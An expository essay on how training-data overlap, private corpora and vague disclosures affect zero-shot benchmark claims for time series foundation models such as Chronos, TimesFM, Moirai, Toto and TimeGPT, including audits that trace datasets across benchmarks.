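# Training data overlap, confidential corpora and the credibility of zero-shot claims for foundation models

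## What a zero-shot claim says and how overlap can undermine it

A time series is a sequence of measurements in order of time, usually at regular intervals, such as a gauge's daily rainfall, a shop's monthly sales or a power grid's hourly load. A time series foundation model is a neural network that developers train once on a very large collection of series from many fields and that users then apply to new series without retraining it. Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai are three of the main families. Developers promote these models for their zero-shot accuracy, which means accuracy on series outside the training data.

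Zero-shot accuracy is hard to check. A model's pretraining corpus, meaning all the data used to train it before its evaluation or release, draws heavily on public archives, and so do the benchmarks used to test it. Some developers also train on data they keep private. A good score can therefore come from forecasting skill, earlier exposure to the answers, or both.

### Why these models depend on benchmarks

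Forecasters used to choose a model, such as an autoregression, which predicts the next value as a weighted sum of the latest ones, and estimate its weights from the past of the series they wanted to forecast. A short series gave poor estimates. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) describes foundation models as a change in the order of these steps. Training comes first, on a large and mixed collection of series. The network then takes the recent history of a new series as input and returns a forecast without changing its parameters, much as a language model continues a prompt.

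To test a model that learns from only one series, a forecaster hides the last year, fits the model to the earlier years and compares its forecast with what happened. This test is fair because the model has seen no data from the hidden year. A foundation model has learned from many other series, and some of them may cover that year. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) points out that splitting one series by date therefore no longer guarantees a fair test.

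Econometricians can also examine a small fitted model by testing its coefficients or tracing how a shock passes through it, but Chen and Wang note that those tools do not carry over directly to the newer models. That leaves running the model on benchmark data and looking at the score. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) add in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* that people use these scores to decide which model to deploy.

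Four collections supply much of that benchmark data:

- **The Monash archive.** Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues (2021), in *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive*, gathered 20 public datasets, from cash withdrawals to electricity use to Wikipedia traffic, along with six single, very long series. They wanted material for models that train across many related series, and most existing archives held unrelated ones.
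- **GIFT-Eval.** Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT-Eval*, combined 23 datasets into 97 test cases, each a particular dataset at a particular sampling frequency and forecast length. The last 10% of each dataset is for testing. They also released a separate corpus of about 230 billion data points for pretraining, without the test data.
- **fev-bench.** Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, set 100 tasks on 96 datasets, some of them from Monash and GIFT-Eval. In 46 of the tasks the model also receives covariates, meaning side information such as prices or promotions.
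- **TIME.** Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *It's TIME*, assembled 50 fresh datasets and 98 tasks, on the reasoning that large corpora have probably absorbed many of the older datasets already.

Fresh test data can later become training data. Shchur and colleagues observe that nothing prevents the developers of later models from training on the TIME datasets too. Overlap is already widespread among older datasets. Of the 401 that Meyer and colleagues traced, only 6% had never been used to train any of the published models they examined.

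### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

In the narrow sense, a zero-shot forecast is one made without updating the model's parameters on the target series. Chen and Wang use the term this way and treat whether the training corpus contained the target series as a separate evaluation question. The broader sense also requires that the model was not trained on the target series earlier. Anyone who runs the released model can confirm that its parameters stay fixed, but ruling out earlier training on the target requires knowing what the corpus contained.

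Even the broader sense has a strict and a lenient version. GIFT-Eval splits each series into an earlier part for training and a final part for testing. Shchur and colleagues hold that if a model is trained on only the earlier part, its forecast of the final part is still not zero-shot, because the training data included the same series. Chen and Wang hold that training on a target's earlier history is not in itself leakage of test data. They ask instead whether the training data included the outcomes to be predicted, or other information that was not available at the time of the forecast. By their account, the corpus of Moirai-2.0 includes historical observations from GIFT-Eval's training portions, while the model is listed on the leaderboard as having no test-data leakage. Both can be true, but the listing would mislead a reader who takes "zero-shot" in the strict sense.

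Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting* that a zero-shot claim is a claim about access to evidence, and that "no parameter updates" leaves the evidence unspecified. Three of their examples qualify as zero-shot in this narrow sense but use different evidence. LLMTime writes the numbers out as digits and has an ordinary language model continue the string, so its evidence is whatever that model learned from text. Chronos relies on patterns stored in its parameters from training on time series. TimeRAF retrieves similar series from an external collection when forecasting and feeds them to the model. Such retrieval adds another route for leakage, since the external collection may cover the test period even if the training corpus does not.

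Kong and colleagues therefore list the least that developers should disclose beside a score:

| Condition | What to disclose | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence access | The main source of evidence, any other source that matters, and where the training or retrieved data came from | Readers cannot tell transfer to new data from reuse of old data |
| Task interface | How the system encodes and scales the numbers, how much history it can use, how far ahead it forecasts and how it generates the forecast | A better encoding passes for a better model |
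| Forecast object and scoring | Whether the score applies to a single path or a distribution, any reduction of one to the other, and the metric | Ranks compare unlike things |
| Prediction-time context | The history, covariates, text or retrieved series that the system receives | One system works from more information than its rival |
| Resource budget | Model size, number of samples, size of the retrieval collection | More computation passes for more skill |

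They would also split leaderboards into three tracks. One would allow only the target's history and a declared pretrained model, another would allow retrieval from a published collection, and the third would allow richer context as long as the developer reports it.

Their paper argues its case without measurements, but there is evidence that such conditions matter. In *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, Sikder and Pillutla (2026) ran four open models on 70 GIFT-Eval cases, once with the history length that the benchmark's reference code sets for each model and once with only 512 time steps. The shorter history raised the error of two models by 15.3% and of a third by 6.2%; they could not establish an effect for the fourth. The leaderboard's entire top ten spans 11.8% on the same cases. No forecasting leaderboard records how much history a model receives.

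The checklist is weak on the item that matters most for overlap, the provenance of the training data. Kong and colleagues ask for it but don't say how detailed it must be. Either "public weather archives" or a list of stations with dates would seem to satisfy them, but only the list would let an outsider check a rain forecast for overlap.

### Three kinds of prior contact

The possibilities are easy to tell apart in an example with rain gauges. Suppose a model in a test must forecast the daily rain at one American gauge in March and April 2013, given the gauge's readings up to the end of February.

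**Direct leakage** means that the test data itself was in the pretraining corpus. Here the corpus contains this gauge's readings for March and April 2013, and the network was trained to continue the same record that it has to continue in the test. Language model researchers call this contamination.

**Indirect leakage** means that the corpus did not contain the test data but did contain correlated series from the same period. For example, the corpus might lack the test gauge but include one in the next county that recorded the same storms on the same days. Yang and colleagues studied American gauges whose records they did not find in the Chronos corpus, and half of them were within 39 kilometres of a gauge whose record was there. They compared each test record with those of the five nearest gauges in the corpus, and the median correlation with the best match was 0.63. The corpus also contained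 the same weather in ERA5, a gridded reconstruction of the past atmosphere.

Using a test series distant from the training data does not prevent leakage when a large enough common cause affects both. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a model that learns the COVID-19 crash from the German DAX index and then forecasts the American S&P 500 over the same weeks. The model can reproduce the shape of the fall even though its training corpus contains no S&P 500 values.

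**Domain familiarity** is skill that comes from training on the same kind of data from other times, with no test observations or correlated series from the test period in the corpus. For example, the corpus might hold decades of American rain records that stop in 2012. From these the network can learn that most days are dry (about 73% of them in Yang and colleagues' data) and how often one wet day follows another, but not what happened in March 2013. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe the same effect in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, where a model trained on a decade of Wikipedia page views has learned how they behave, and next January's will behave much the same way. Researchers disagree on whether domain familiarity should count as leakage.

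These definitions differ on how to treat the same record held at several frequencies, such as hourly readings and daily totals, which is common in archives. Under the rules of fev-bench, training on the hourly version and testing on the daily one does not count as overlap. Meyer and colleagues would count it as indirect leakage. Their view is more convincing for totals like these, because adding up 24 hourly readings gives the daily test value exactly.

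### How forecasts are scored

The usual baseline is the **seasonal naive** forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier, such as last Monday's value for next Monday or last December's for next December. It takes almost no computation, so a model that cannot beat it has little practical value.

**MASE**, the mean absolute scaled error, is a model's average error divided by the average error that the naive method made over the history of the series, so lower is better. Suppose a shop sells 10, 20, 30 and 20 units in the four quarters of one year and 12, 23, 31 and 22 in the next. The naive forecast for the second year repeats the first, so it is off by 2, 3, 1 and 2 units, an average of 2. If a model forecasts 13, 24, 33 and 23 for the third year and actual sales are 14, 25, 32 and 26, its errors are 1, 1, 1 and 3, an average of 1.5. Its MASE is therefore 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75.

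MASE divides a model's error by the naive forecast's average error in the history, so a score of 1 does not mean that the model matched the naive forecast in the test period. In the third year the naive forecast is off by 2, 2, 1 and 4 units, an average of 2.25, which gives it a MASE of 1.125. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's tests the seasonal naive method scored from 0.82 on monthly Wikipedia page views to 2.4 on daily exchange rates. GIFT-Eval therefore divides a model's MASE by the naive forecast's MASE on the same case. The shop's model would score 0.75 ÷ 1.125, or about 0.67, so its error is about a third lower than the naive forecast's.

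The scaling in MASE fails when a series hardly changes, because the divisor is then close to zero. Moghadasi and Ghaderi had this problem with a column for hydroelectric output in a part of Denmark that produces no hydropower. That one series out of 47 raised the average MASE of two neural models into the millions.

Many models predict a range of outcomes instead of a single number, and **CRPS**, the continuous ranked probability score, measures the error of the whole predicted distribution. Benchmarks approximate it by averaging a penalty over nine quantiles, and lower scores are again better. The outcome should fall below the 90% quantile nine times in ten, for example, so the penalty for each unit by which it lands above that quantile is nine times the penalty for each unit below.

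Studies of leakage also use two other measures. **Token cross-entropy** applies to models such as the original Chronos, which sorts values into bins, or tokens, and assigns a probability to each bin. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct bin, so it is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 1.39 for one quarter. **AUROC** measures how well a detector distinguishes training data from other data. It is the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a random item from the training corpus than to a random item from outside it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

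### What a partial overlap does to a ranking

Leakage seldom covers a whole benchmark, and averaging over all the datasets dilutes its effect without removing it. For each of its 97 cases, GIFT-Eval divides the model's error by that of the seasonal naive forecast, then takes the geometric mean of the 97 ratios (the 97th root of their product). If leakage cuts the error by a fraction *c* on *k* of the cases, the aggregate is multiplied by (1 − *c*) to the power *k*/97. This factor is the same whichever cases are affected and however accurate the model would have been on them without leakage.

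Suppose 23 of the 97 cases leaked and the error on each fell by 20%. The aggregate error would then be multiplied by 0.8 to the power 23/97, or 0.948, a drop of about 5%.

A 5% improvement is large among current models. *t0* (2026), a paper that introduces a forecasting model of that name, lists the GIFT-Eval scores of released zero-shot models. By CRPS, TimesFM-3.0 leads with 0.4557, Granite-PatchTST-FM follows with 0.4672, and Toto-2.0-1B is sixth with 0.4784. Lowering Toto-2.0-1B's score by 5% would give 0.454 and put it first. The same reduction would move TimesFM-2.5 from eleventh to second. Nothing suggests that any of these models gained in this way, but their scores are close enough that such a gain would change the ranking. If the benefit were only 10% per case, the same 23 cases would still lower a score by 2.5%, which is the gap between second place and first. Two leaked cases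 with a 20% benefit each would close the gap between fourth and third.

Three datasets could supply 23 cases. Sikder and Pillutla count 28 datasets behind the 97 cases, and four of those datasets supply eight cases each, so any three of the four would supply 24.

Sikder and Pillutla calculated the smallest true difference that a standard test on GIFT-Eval's datasets would detect four times out of five. For neighbours in the top ten, under the geometric mean, it is 0.0497 on a logarithmic scale, while the typical gap between them is 0.0045. The gain from the leak in the example is 0.053, nearly twelve times the typical gap but barely above the limit of detection. A leak could therefore move a model past most of its rivals and be hard to distinguish from luck, and even a clear difference would not show what caused it. GIFT-Eval relies on developers to report overlap themselves. In September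 2026, 17 of its 130 registered entries declared test-data leakage, and none of those 17 was in the top ten.

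## What developers disclose about their training corpora

GIFT-Eval's reliance on self-reported overlap would matter little if anyone could search the training corpora, but that is possible for only a few models. For the rest, developers provide some of the files, a list of datasets, a brief description of subject areas, or only a promise.

### Four grades of disclosure

Disclosures differ in what they allow an outsider to verify:

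- Released files: the outsider can download the training series and search them for a test series, which may be there under another name.
- A list of datasets: the outsider can compare names with those in a benchmark, but has to guess which version, period and sampling frequency the developer used.
- A summary by domain, such as "energy, weather and finance": the outsider learns that overlap is possible, but not whether it occurred.
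- A bare assurance, such as "overlaps were excluded": the outsider can only take the developer's word for it.

One corpus often combines parts with different grades of openness, and the least open part limits what anyone can confirm. Finding a test series in a single released file is enough to show that it was in the corpus, but a zero-shot claim in the broad sense requires showing that it was absent, which means searching every part.

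Google, Salesforce and Datadog let users download their models' weights. This helps users test how a model behaves, but they cannot read from the weights which time series it was trained on.

### TimeGPT

Nixtla, a forecasting company, introduced TimeGPT in 2023 and sells access to it. In *TimeGPT-1*, Garza, Challu and Mergenthaler-Canseco (2023) write that, to their knowledge, the model's training corpus is the largest collection of publicly available time series, with over 100 billion data points. They name eleven domains, including finance, weather, web traffic and banking, but no datasets. Nixtla's entry in Microsoft's Azure model catalogue, also titled *TimeGPT-1*, shortens the list to four domains. Nixtla's *TimeGPT FAQ* still uses the phrase "largest publicly available time series dataset", but it doesn't name the datasets either.

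Garza and colleagues reject the usual split of each series by date because they think a foundation model should be able to predict completely new series. They report results on more than 300,000 series that they say TimeGPT never saw in training, but they do not list those series either. All six of the test domains they name have a counterpart among the training domains, so the same archives could have supplied both. On monthly series, TimeGPT's error was 27.3% below that of the seasonal naive forecast, and the error of the best rival, a neural network called NHITS, was 26.2% below, so a small overlap between training and test data could account for the difference between the two models.

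Nixtla has told individual users more about its training data than it has published. A University of Auckland researcher who was testing TimeGPT on flu surveillance figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked whether the training data included them. Nixtla replied on its support channel that it had not released the data "for strategic reasons", but that the researcher could safely assume the model had been trained on at least part of that dataset. The test therefore did not qualify as zero-shot, though it would have appeared to without that reply. A University College London researcher working with share indices, oil prices and exchange rates asked for a cutoff date, and Nixtla answered that it was safe to forecast from 1 January 2024. Neither reply specifies a version of the model, and users who don't ask may not learn that their test data overlaps with the training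 data.

Other testers have had to guess what TimeGPT's training corpus contains. Graser (2025), in *The quest for a fair TimeGPT benchmark*, had concluded from an earlier trial that it probably included BikeNYC, a popular dataset on bicycle traffic in New York. Graser then searched Austria's open government data portal for a more obscure dataset and chose bike-share records from 120 stations in Vienna, covering May to December 2019. This was a sensible choice because obscure data is less likely to be in the corpus. Overlap is still possible, however, because the portal is public too and Nixtla describes its corpus as the largest public collection there is.

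Nixtla has disclosed less about its training data with later versions of TimeGPT. *TimeGPT 2* (Tran, 2025) announced three new models in October 2025, and Nixtla's *TimeGPT 2.1* followed that December. Both announcements claim top positions on GIFT-Eval and other benchmarks and offer reproducible results on request, but neither mentions training data. In May 2026 Nixtla advertised TimeGPT forecasts for 145,063 Wikipedia traffic series as zero-shot, with an error 18.8% below that of a leading statistical entry on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. The series have been public for years, and web traffic is one of the eleven domains in the 2023 paper, so readers would need to know whether TimeGPT had trained on them to judge the zero-shot claim.

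### TimesFM

Google names its main sources and gives dates for some of them. Google Research's announcement of the first TimesFM, *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting*, describes a corpus of 100 billion points from public datasets, including Google Trends search data and Wikipedia page views. Google added synthetic series from statistical models or physical simulations.

For TimesFM 2.5, Google Research lists GIFT-Eval Pretrain (the training corpus that comes with the GIFT-Eval benchmark), Wikipedia page views up to November 2023, top Google Trends queries up to the end of 2022, and "synthetic and augmented data". *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, the model card for the 2026 version, has the same list, except that Google left out the parts of GIFT-Eval Pretrain that overlap with fev-bench.

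If GIFT-Eval Pretrain contains datasets that overlap with fev-bench, and the older TimesFM 2.5 trained on it without that exclusion, then TimesFM 2.5 probably saw some of fev-bench's data. A corpus can be clean only with respect to a particular benchmark, and permitted training data becomes leaked test data if a new benchmark includes it.

The cutoff dates are the most useful part of Google's disclosure, because an outsider who tests TimesFM 3.0 on Wikipedia traffic from 2025 knows that the page-view data cannot contain the answers. The other entries are less informative. "Augmented" data normally starts from recorded series, but the card does not identify them, nor does it list the Wikipedia pages or search queries. For details it refers to the paper on the first TimesFM, although the corpus has since grown from 100 billion points to the more than one trillion reported in the announcement,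 *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026). The announcement also reports first place among pretrained models on GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME. The card's exclusions cover the first two benchmarks but do not mention TIME.

### Shared public collections

Several developers have released training corpora that outsiders can search. Amazon published the recorded datasets used to train Chronos, together with a million synthetic series, and other developers have since trained models on both. For Chronos-2, Amazon also used synthetic data that imposes multivariate structure on single series, so that the model could learn how one series depends on another. Salesforce released LOTSA, the archive used to train the first Moirai. Time-300B, the corpus of about 300 billion points used to train Time-MoE, another large forecasting model, is also public.

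GIFT-Eval Pretrain, a subset of LOTSA, is now widely used for training. Google used it for TimesFM 2.5 and 3.0, Salesforce for Moirai 2.0 and Datadog for its first Toto model. TiRex, a smaller model, uses part of it along with Chronos data, and Sundial's trillion-point corpus, TimeBench, includes both LOTSA and the Chronos collection. One search of GIFT-Eval Pretrain therefore covers part of the training data of several competing models, and any duplicate its curators missed would affect all of them.

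Published sizes are a poor basis for comparing training corpora. Liu, Aksu and colleagues (2025) report in *Moirai 2.0* that GIFT-Eval Pretrain has 230 billion observations, although it is only part of LOTSA, which officially has 27 billion. They explain in a footnote that the LOTSA figure counts all the variables recorded at one moment as a single observation, whereas theirs counts each variable separately. Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues (2025) state in *This Time is Different* that Toto's training data contains 1.59 trillion unique recorded points, four times as many as the corpus of the first TimesFM. That would make the TimesFM corpus about 400 billion points, not the 100 billion that Google announced.

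### Moirai 2.0 and Toto

Salesforce trained Moirai 2.0 on 36 million public, synthetic and private series from five sources: the GIFT-Eval Pretrain dataset; the training portion of the GIFT-Eval benchmark; 30 million series made by mixing recorded Chronos series; a million synthetic series; and 2.15 million daily series of the company's private telemetry (automatic measurements from running computer systems). The telemetry makes up about 6% of the series and 0.5% of the observations. Liu and colleagues nevertheless call it a core component, but do not say what share of the training used it.

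Their 30 million mixtures contain 63 billion observations, or 2,100 each on average, which fits the stated range of lengths from 128 to 4,096. The private series contain 1.48 billion daily observations, or an average of 688 days per series, though the text describes a period of approximately one year from January 2024. A longer period than the text suggests might explain the difference, but only someone with the files can check.

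An outsider also cannot tell which source helped. Salesforce trained one version of the network on GIFT-Eval Pretrain alone and another with the same architecture on the full corpus. The full corpus lowered the MASE on GIFT-Eval from 0.929 to 0.85 (about 8%) and the CRPS from 0.647 to 0.58 (about 10%). But it added all four other sources at once, including the private telemetry and the earlier history of the test series.

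Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, used far more private data. Cohen and colleagues report that 43% of Toto's training mixture came from the company's monitoring of its own systems and about 33% was synthetic, leaving roughly a quarter for public data. The public data came from GIFT-Eval Pretrain and the Chronos collection. They named nine of the Chronos datasets and removed those that overlap with GIFT-Eval.

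Datadog dropped public data from the successor's pretraining. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) reports a mixture of 42.5% telemetry and 57.5% synthetic data. Datadog chose it through an automatic search, training a small network on many candidate mixtures of five sources and scoring each on GIFT-Eval's validation data. The best mixtures contained no public data. Datadog then made a separate fine-tuned version, with public data in the mixture, for the part of the leaderboard that allows training on GIFT-Eval's training portion, but it does not base its zero-shot claims on that version.

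The table sets these disclosures side by side. "None mentioned" means only that the developer's description contains no such data.

| Model | Described by | Public recorded data | Confidential data | Synthetic data | Files to download | Removal of benchmark data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT-1 | Garza and colleagues | Over 100 billion points, by domain | None mentioned | None mentioned | None | Assurance that test series were unseen |
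| TimeGPT-2 and 2.1 | Tran; Nixtla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None | Not disclosed |
| TimesFM 2.5 | Google Research | GIFT-Eval Pretrain, Wikipedia page views, Google Trends | None mentioned | Yes, unspecified | GIFT-Eval Pretrain | GIFT-Eval only, by choice of corpus |
| TimesFM 3.0 | Google Research | Same sources, less the fev-bench overlaps | None mentioned | Yes, unspecified | GIFT-Eval Pretrain | GIFT-Eval and fev-bench; TIME unmentioned |
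| Chronos | Cohen and colleagues; Liu and colleagues | Named datasets, also in mixtures | None mentioned | KernelSynth | Yes | Some datasets overlap with GIFT-Eval |
| Moirai 1.0 | Liu and colleagues | LOTSA | None mentioned | None mentioned | Yes | Leaderboard version uses GIFT-Eval Pretrain instead |
| Moirai 2.0 | Liu and colleagues | GIFT-Eval Pretrain and training portion; 30 million mixtures | 2.15 million Salesforce series | 1 million KernelSynth series | Public sources and KernelSynth | Mixtures use only Chronos data without GIFT-Eval overlap |
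| Toto 1.0 | Cohen and colleagues | GIFT-Eval Pretrain and Chronos data, about 24% | Datadog telemetry, 43% | About 33% | Public sources | Chronos datasets that overlap with GIFT-Eval removed |
| Toto 2.0, base | Khwaja and colleagues | None | Datadog telemetry, 42.5% | 57.5% | No telemetry | No public data to remove; tuned on GIFT-Eval validation data |
| Toto 2.0, fine-tuned | Khwaja and colleagues | GIFT-Eval Pretrain and Chronos data, 45%; GIFT-Eval training portion, 15% | Datadog telemetry, 30% | 10% | Public sources | Chronos data without overlap; training portion declared |

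Chronos and the first Moirai rank highest on the four grades. Moirai 2.0 and Toto 1.0 combine released files with private data that outsiders know only by description. TimesFM has one released collection and a short list of other sources. TimeGPT-1 has a summary by domain and an assurance, and its successors have neither.

Moirai 1.0 shows why a disclosure must specify which model weights it covers. Salesforce trained the published model on LOTSA, but the GIFT-Eval leaderboard lists a version of Moirai 1.0 trained on the non-leaking subset. Someone who downloads "Moirai" and repeats the benchmark could be testing a different model from the one on the leaderboard.

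Where developers do remove benchmark data, they remove whole datasets. By the argument of Meyer and colleagues, that leaves indirect leakage in place.

### How programs make training series

The methods in the table's synthetic columns affect leakage very differently. Amazon's researchers introduced two of them, KernelSynth and TSMixup, with Chronos, and both are now widely used.

KernelSynth makes series from mathematical functions alone. It relies on Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over whole curves. A function called a kernel controls what the curves look like by fixing how strongly the values at any two times move together. With a periodic kernel, for example, values 24 steps apart can be nearly equal, and the curves then have a daily cycle. The procedure has three steps:

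1. The program picks several kernels at random from a bank that contains kernels for trends, local changes and seasonal cycles.
2. It combines them with randomly chosen additions and multiplications. Adding a trend kernel to a daily cycle gives a cycle on a slope. Multiplying them gives a cycle whose swings change in size over time.
3. It draws one random curve from the resulting Gaussian process and saves it as a training series.

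KernelSynth generates series without using any real measurements. A series may resemble electricity demand because both have a daily cycle, but it cannot contain the demand recorded on a particular day. The choice of kernels reflects what the designers know about real data, so training on these series exposes the model to general patterns in such data but not to any test observations.

TSMixup starts from recorded data. It adapts mixup, a method from image classification that blends pairs of training pictures. Liu and colleagues describe the steps as they applied them to Moirai 2.0, with settings taken from TiRex:

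1. The program draws a number *k* from 1 to 4, each equally likely, and a length between 128 and 4,096 steps.
2. It takes *k* stretches of that length from the recorded training series.
3. It adds them together with weights that are not negative and sum to one.

The new series is *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ, where each *x* is a recorded stretch and each *w* is its weight. When *k* is 1, the only weight must be 1, so the output is a piece of the original recording. This happens in a quarter of the draws, so about 7.5 million of the 30 million mixtures in Moirai 2.0's corpus should be unmixed recordings.

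True mixtures also retain much of the series they combine. If the program blends two rain gauges with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a storm that brought 40 mm to the first gauge and none to the second appears in the mixture as 28 mm, in the same position relative to the surrounding days. If the two series are unrelated and vary equally strongly, the correlation between the mixture and the first gauge is 0.7 ÷ √(0.7² + 0.3²), or about 0.92. With equal weights it is 0.71, and with four equally weighted gauges it is still 0.5. For comparison, Yang and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.63 for the best-matching nearby gauge.

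If a test series goes into TSMixup, the output contains test data, sometimes unchanged, so developers have to remove benchmark data before mixing. For Moirai 2.0, Salesforce mixed only Chronos datasets that do not overlap with GIFT-Eval. When a model card lists "synthetic and augmented data" without further detail, readers cannot tell whether the developer removed benchmark data first, or whether the data resembles KernelSynth's output or TSMixup's.

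Augmentation can preserve even more of the original data than mixing does. During Toto's training, Datadog sometimes combined variables from unrelated sources, such as telemetry and a public dataset, into one multivariate series without changing their values. Cohen and colleagues also shifted the starting points of series at random so that the network could not memorise them by their position in the fixed-length blocks it reads.

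### The case for and against confidential data

A company's own telemetry is unlikely to contain a public test set. Salesforce's private series begin in January 2024 and the Monash archive dates from 2021, so the private series can contain neither Monash's test values nor correlated data from the same months. Khwaja and colleagues argue more broadly that, because Toto 2.0's base models were trained on no public series, good results on public benchmarks are stronger evidence of generalisation across domains than the same results from a model trained on public archives. This argument is persuasive as far as direct leakage goes, provided that the description of the corpus is correct.

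Their further statement that the base models have never seen any public evaluation domain is too strong, because GIFT-Eval includes BizITObs, a group of datasets from business and IT monitoring, which is Datadog's own field. Datadog also used GIFT-Eval's validation data to choose the training mixture, several features of the architecture, the learning rates and the way training winds down. This tuning doesn't put test observations into the corpus, but it means that Toto 2.0 was evaluated on GIFT-Eval with settings Datadog had chosen for their performance on that benchmark, which a reader would not guess from "no public data".

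The larger objection is that nobody outside Datadog can confirm the description. Cohen and colleagues explain that the company used engineers' dashboards, alerts and notebooks to guide its selection of Toto's telemetry, then discarded the queries and identifiers and kept only the numbers. This protects the company's systems from exposure, but it also means that even an auditor with full access could not look up a series by name and would have to compare values.

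Private data can also give its owner an advantage on a benchmark from the same source. Datadog published such a benchmark, BOOM (the Benchmark of Observability Metrics), along with the first Toto. It contains about 350 million observations from 2,807 queries to Datadog's monitoring platform about measures such as processor load, failed requests and database response times. The data are difficult, with long flat stretches, sudden spikes and a median of 60 related variables per series. Anyone can download the data and the evaluation code.

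Datadog explains more specifically than most developers how it kept training and test data apart. The training data came only from production, the systems that serve customers, but excluded the customers' own data. The test data, BOOM, came only from staging, a separate environment where engineers try out changes before release. Because the platform isolates the two environments, Cohen and colleagues write, "we can be certain there is no leakage".

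If the isolation works as described, it rules out direct leakage, since no stored series can belong to both environments. Indirect leakage is still possible because staging environments usually run much the same software as production, often at the same time, so a faulty release or an outage at a shared cloud provider can affect data from both. The description of Toto 2.0's telemetry mentions more sources and more recent periods than before, but does not repeat the rule about production and staging.

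Toto's training data certainly covered BOOM's domain, since both came from the same company's systems through the same query language. Its competitors were not trained on data from this source, and the results suggest that this gave Toto an advantage. Toto 1.0's MASE was 15% lower than that of TimesFM 2.0 on BOOM, but only 1% lower on GIFT-Eval. Its CRPS was 16% lower on BOOM and 6% lower on GIFT-Eval. Leakage may explain part of this contrast, because Cohen and colleagues note that several of Toto's competitors had known partial leakage on GIFT-Eval, which would have improved their scores there.

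The second generation is a clearer case because two models change order between benchmarks. On BOOM, the 22-million-parameter version of Toto 2.0 has an average CRPS rank of 5.53, well ahead of Chronos-2 at 7.39. On GIFT-Eval, Chronos-2 is ahead, with 23.5 against 26.8. Even the smallest Toto 2.0, with 4 million parameters to Chronos-2's 120 million, does slightly better on BOOM.

BOOM is more useful for comparing the models that Datadog did not make. Those models had no public copy of BOOM to train on before its release in 2025, and no access to Datadog's telemetry. Among Toto 1.0's main rivals, TimesFM 2.0 had the lowest MASE on GIFT-Eval at 0.680, followed by Chronos-Bolt at 0.725 and the best Moirai at 0.785. On BOOM, the best Moirai had the lowest of the three at 0.710, and the other two scored 0.725 and 0.726. Both leakage on GIFT-Eval and the difference in subject matter could have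 contributed to this reversal.

Toto's advantage could come from its architecture as well as its training data. Datadog designed the network for telemetry, with components for heavy-tailed values and for many variables at once. Training the same network with and without the telemetry and testing both versions on BOOM would separate the two effects, but only Datadog has the data to train the version with telemetry.

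## Audits that trace datasets from corpus to benchmark

Meyer and colleagues compared developers' disclosures for 22 time series foundation models in a lineage audit, which traces the datasets used to train and test each model. The audit, revised in February 2026, covers models published up to January 2026 at leading machine learning venues such as ICML and NeurIPS.

For every model, they gave each dataset one of three roles:

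- Pre-training: the developers used the dataset only for the initial training and left it out of their evaluation.
- Train/test: the developers split the dataset by date, trained or fine-tuned on the earlier part and tested on the later part.
- Zero-shot: the developers kept the whole dataset out of training and used it only for testing.

No register lists these roles, so Meyer and colleagues had to work them out from each paper and its appendix, and sometimes from the source code. The audit therefore reflects what developers reported about their corpora and does not show what the files contained.

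One audit found 401 datasets, which every team had combined differently. Of these, 94% had been used to train or fine-tune at least one model, leaving about 24 that had not. The Australian Electricity Demand dataset from the Monash archive was used to train Lag-Llama and Timer, used for train/test evaluation of Moirai, and counted as zero-shot for Chronos and TimesFM. A table comparing the five models on this dataset would therefore mix different kinds of test.

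The 6% figure covers only datasets that none of the 22 models used, so it can be small even if each model used only a modest share. If each had trained on a random 12% of the datasets, the share used by none would also be 6% (0.88^22). In practice, developers tend to choose the same popular datasets, so the average share is probably higher than 12%, but two particular models could still have far more than 24 datasets that neither had used. The count also excludes a dataset even if a developer trained on only its earlier part, which some researchers would accept in a zero-shot test.

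In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, Hyndman cites the 6% figure, calls public benchmark scores increasingly unreliable, and recommends testing a model on one's own data, with forecasts from a series of successive dates. This is good advice for someone choosing a model, but it doesn't help a reader compare published results. Testing only on the 24 unused datasets would create a different problem, because rankings depend heavily on which datasets a tester selects. Roque, Cerqueira and colleagues (2025), cited by Meyer and colleagues, found that 46% of the models they compared could be made to look like the best with only four hand-picked datasets.

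### Why matching names is not enough

Archives copy datasets from one another and often change the data. The Monash archive contains a subset of Australian Electricity Demand under another name, with the values divided by 1,000. A dataset originally called ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014 appears as "Electricity" in the Monash and Autoformer collections and as "ECL" in the Informer collection. A developer who removes "Electricity" from a training corpus may therefore leave the same dataset in under the name "ECL".

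The dates given for a dataset can also be misleading. *TSFM-Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of forecasting models, describes its copy of this electricity dataset as covering July 2016 to July 2019, although the original title gives the years as 2011 to 2014. Anyone who checked a model's training cutoff against the later dates could be wrong by several years.

Matching datasets by name can also suggest an overlap where there is none. Monash and GluonTS, a forecasting software library, both offer a dataset of New York car rides from 2015 and cite the same source for it. Meyer and colleagues compared the values and found Lyft's vehicles in one dataset and Uber's in the other.

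Their most complicated case is a set of solar power records. The original provider publishes data for all US states, and Amazon took it directly from the provider for the Chronos corpus, at five-minute and hourly intervals. The repository for LSTNet, an older forecasting network, includes only the Alabama part of this data. GIFT-Eval's solar test data comes from that repository, at ten-minute, hourly, daily and weekly intervals. Monash also has the Alabama records, at ten-minute and weekly intervals, and Lag-Llama and TinyTimeMixer (TTM), a small model from IBM, were trained on that version.

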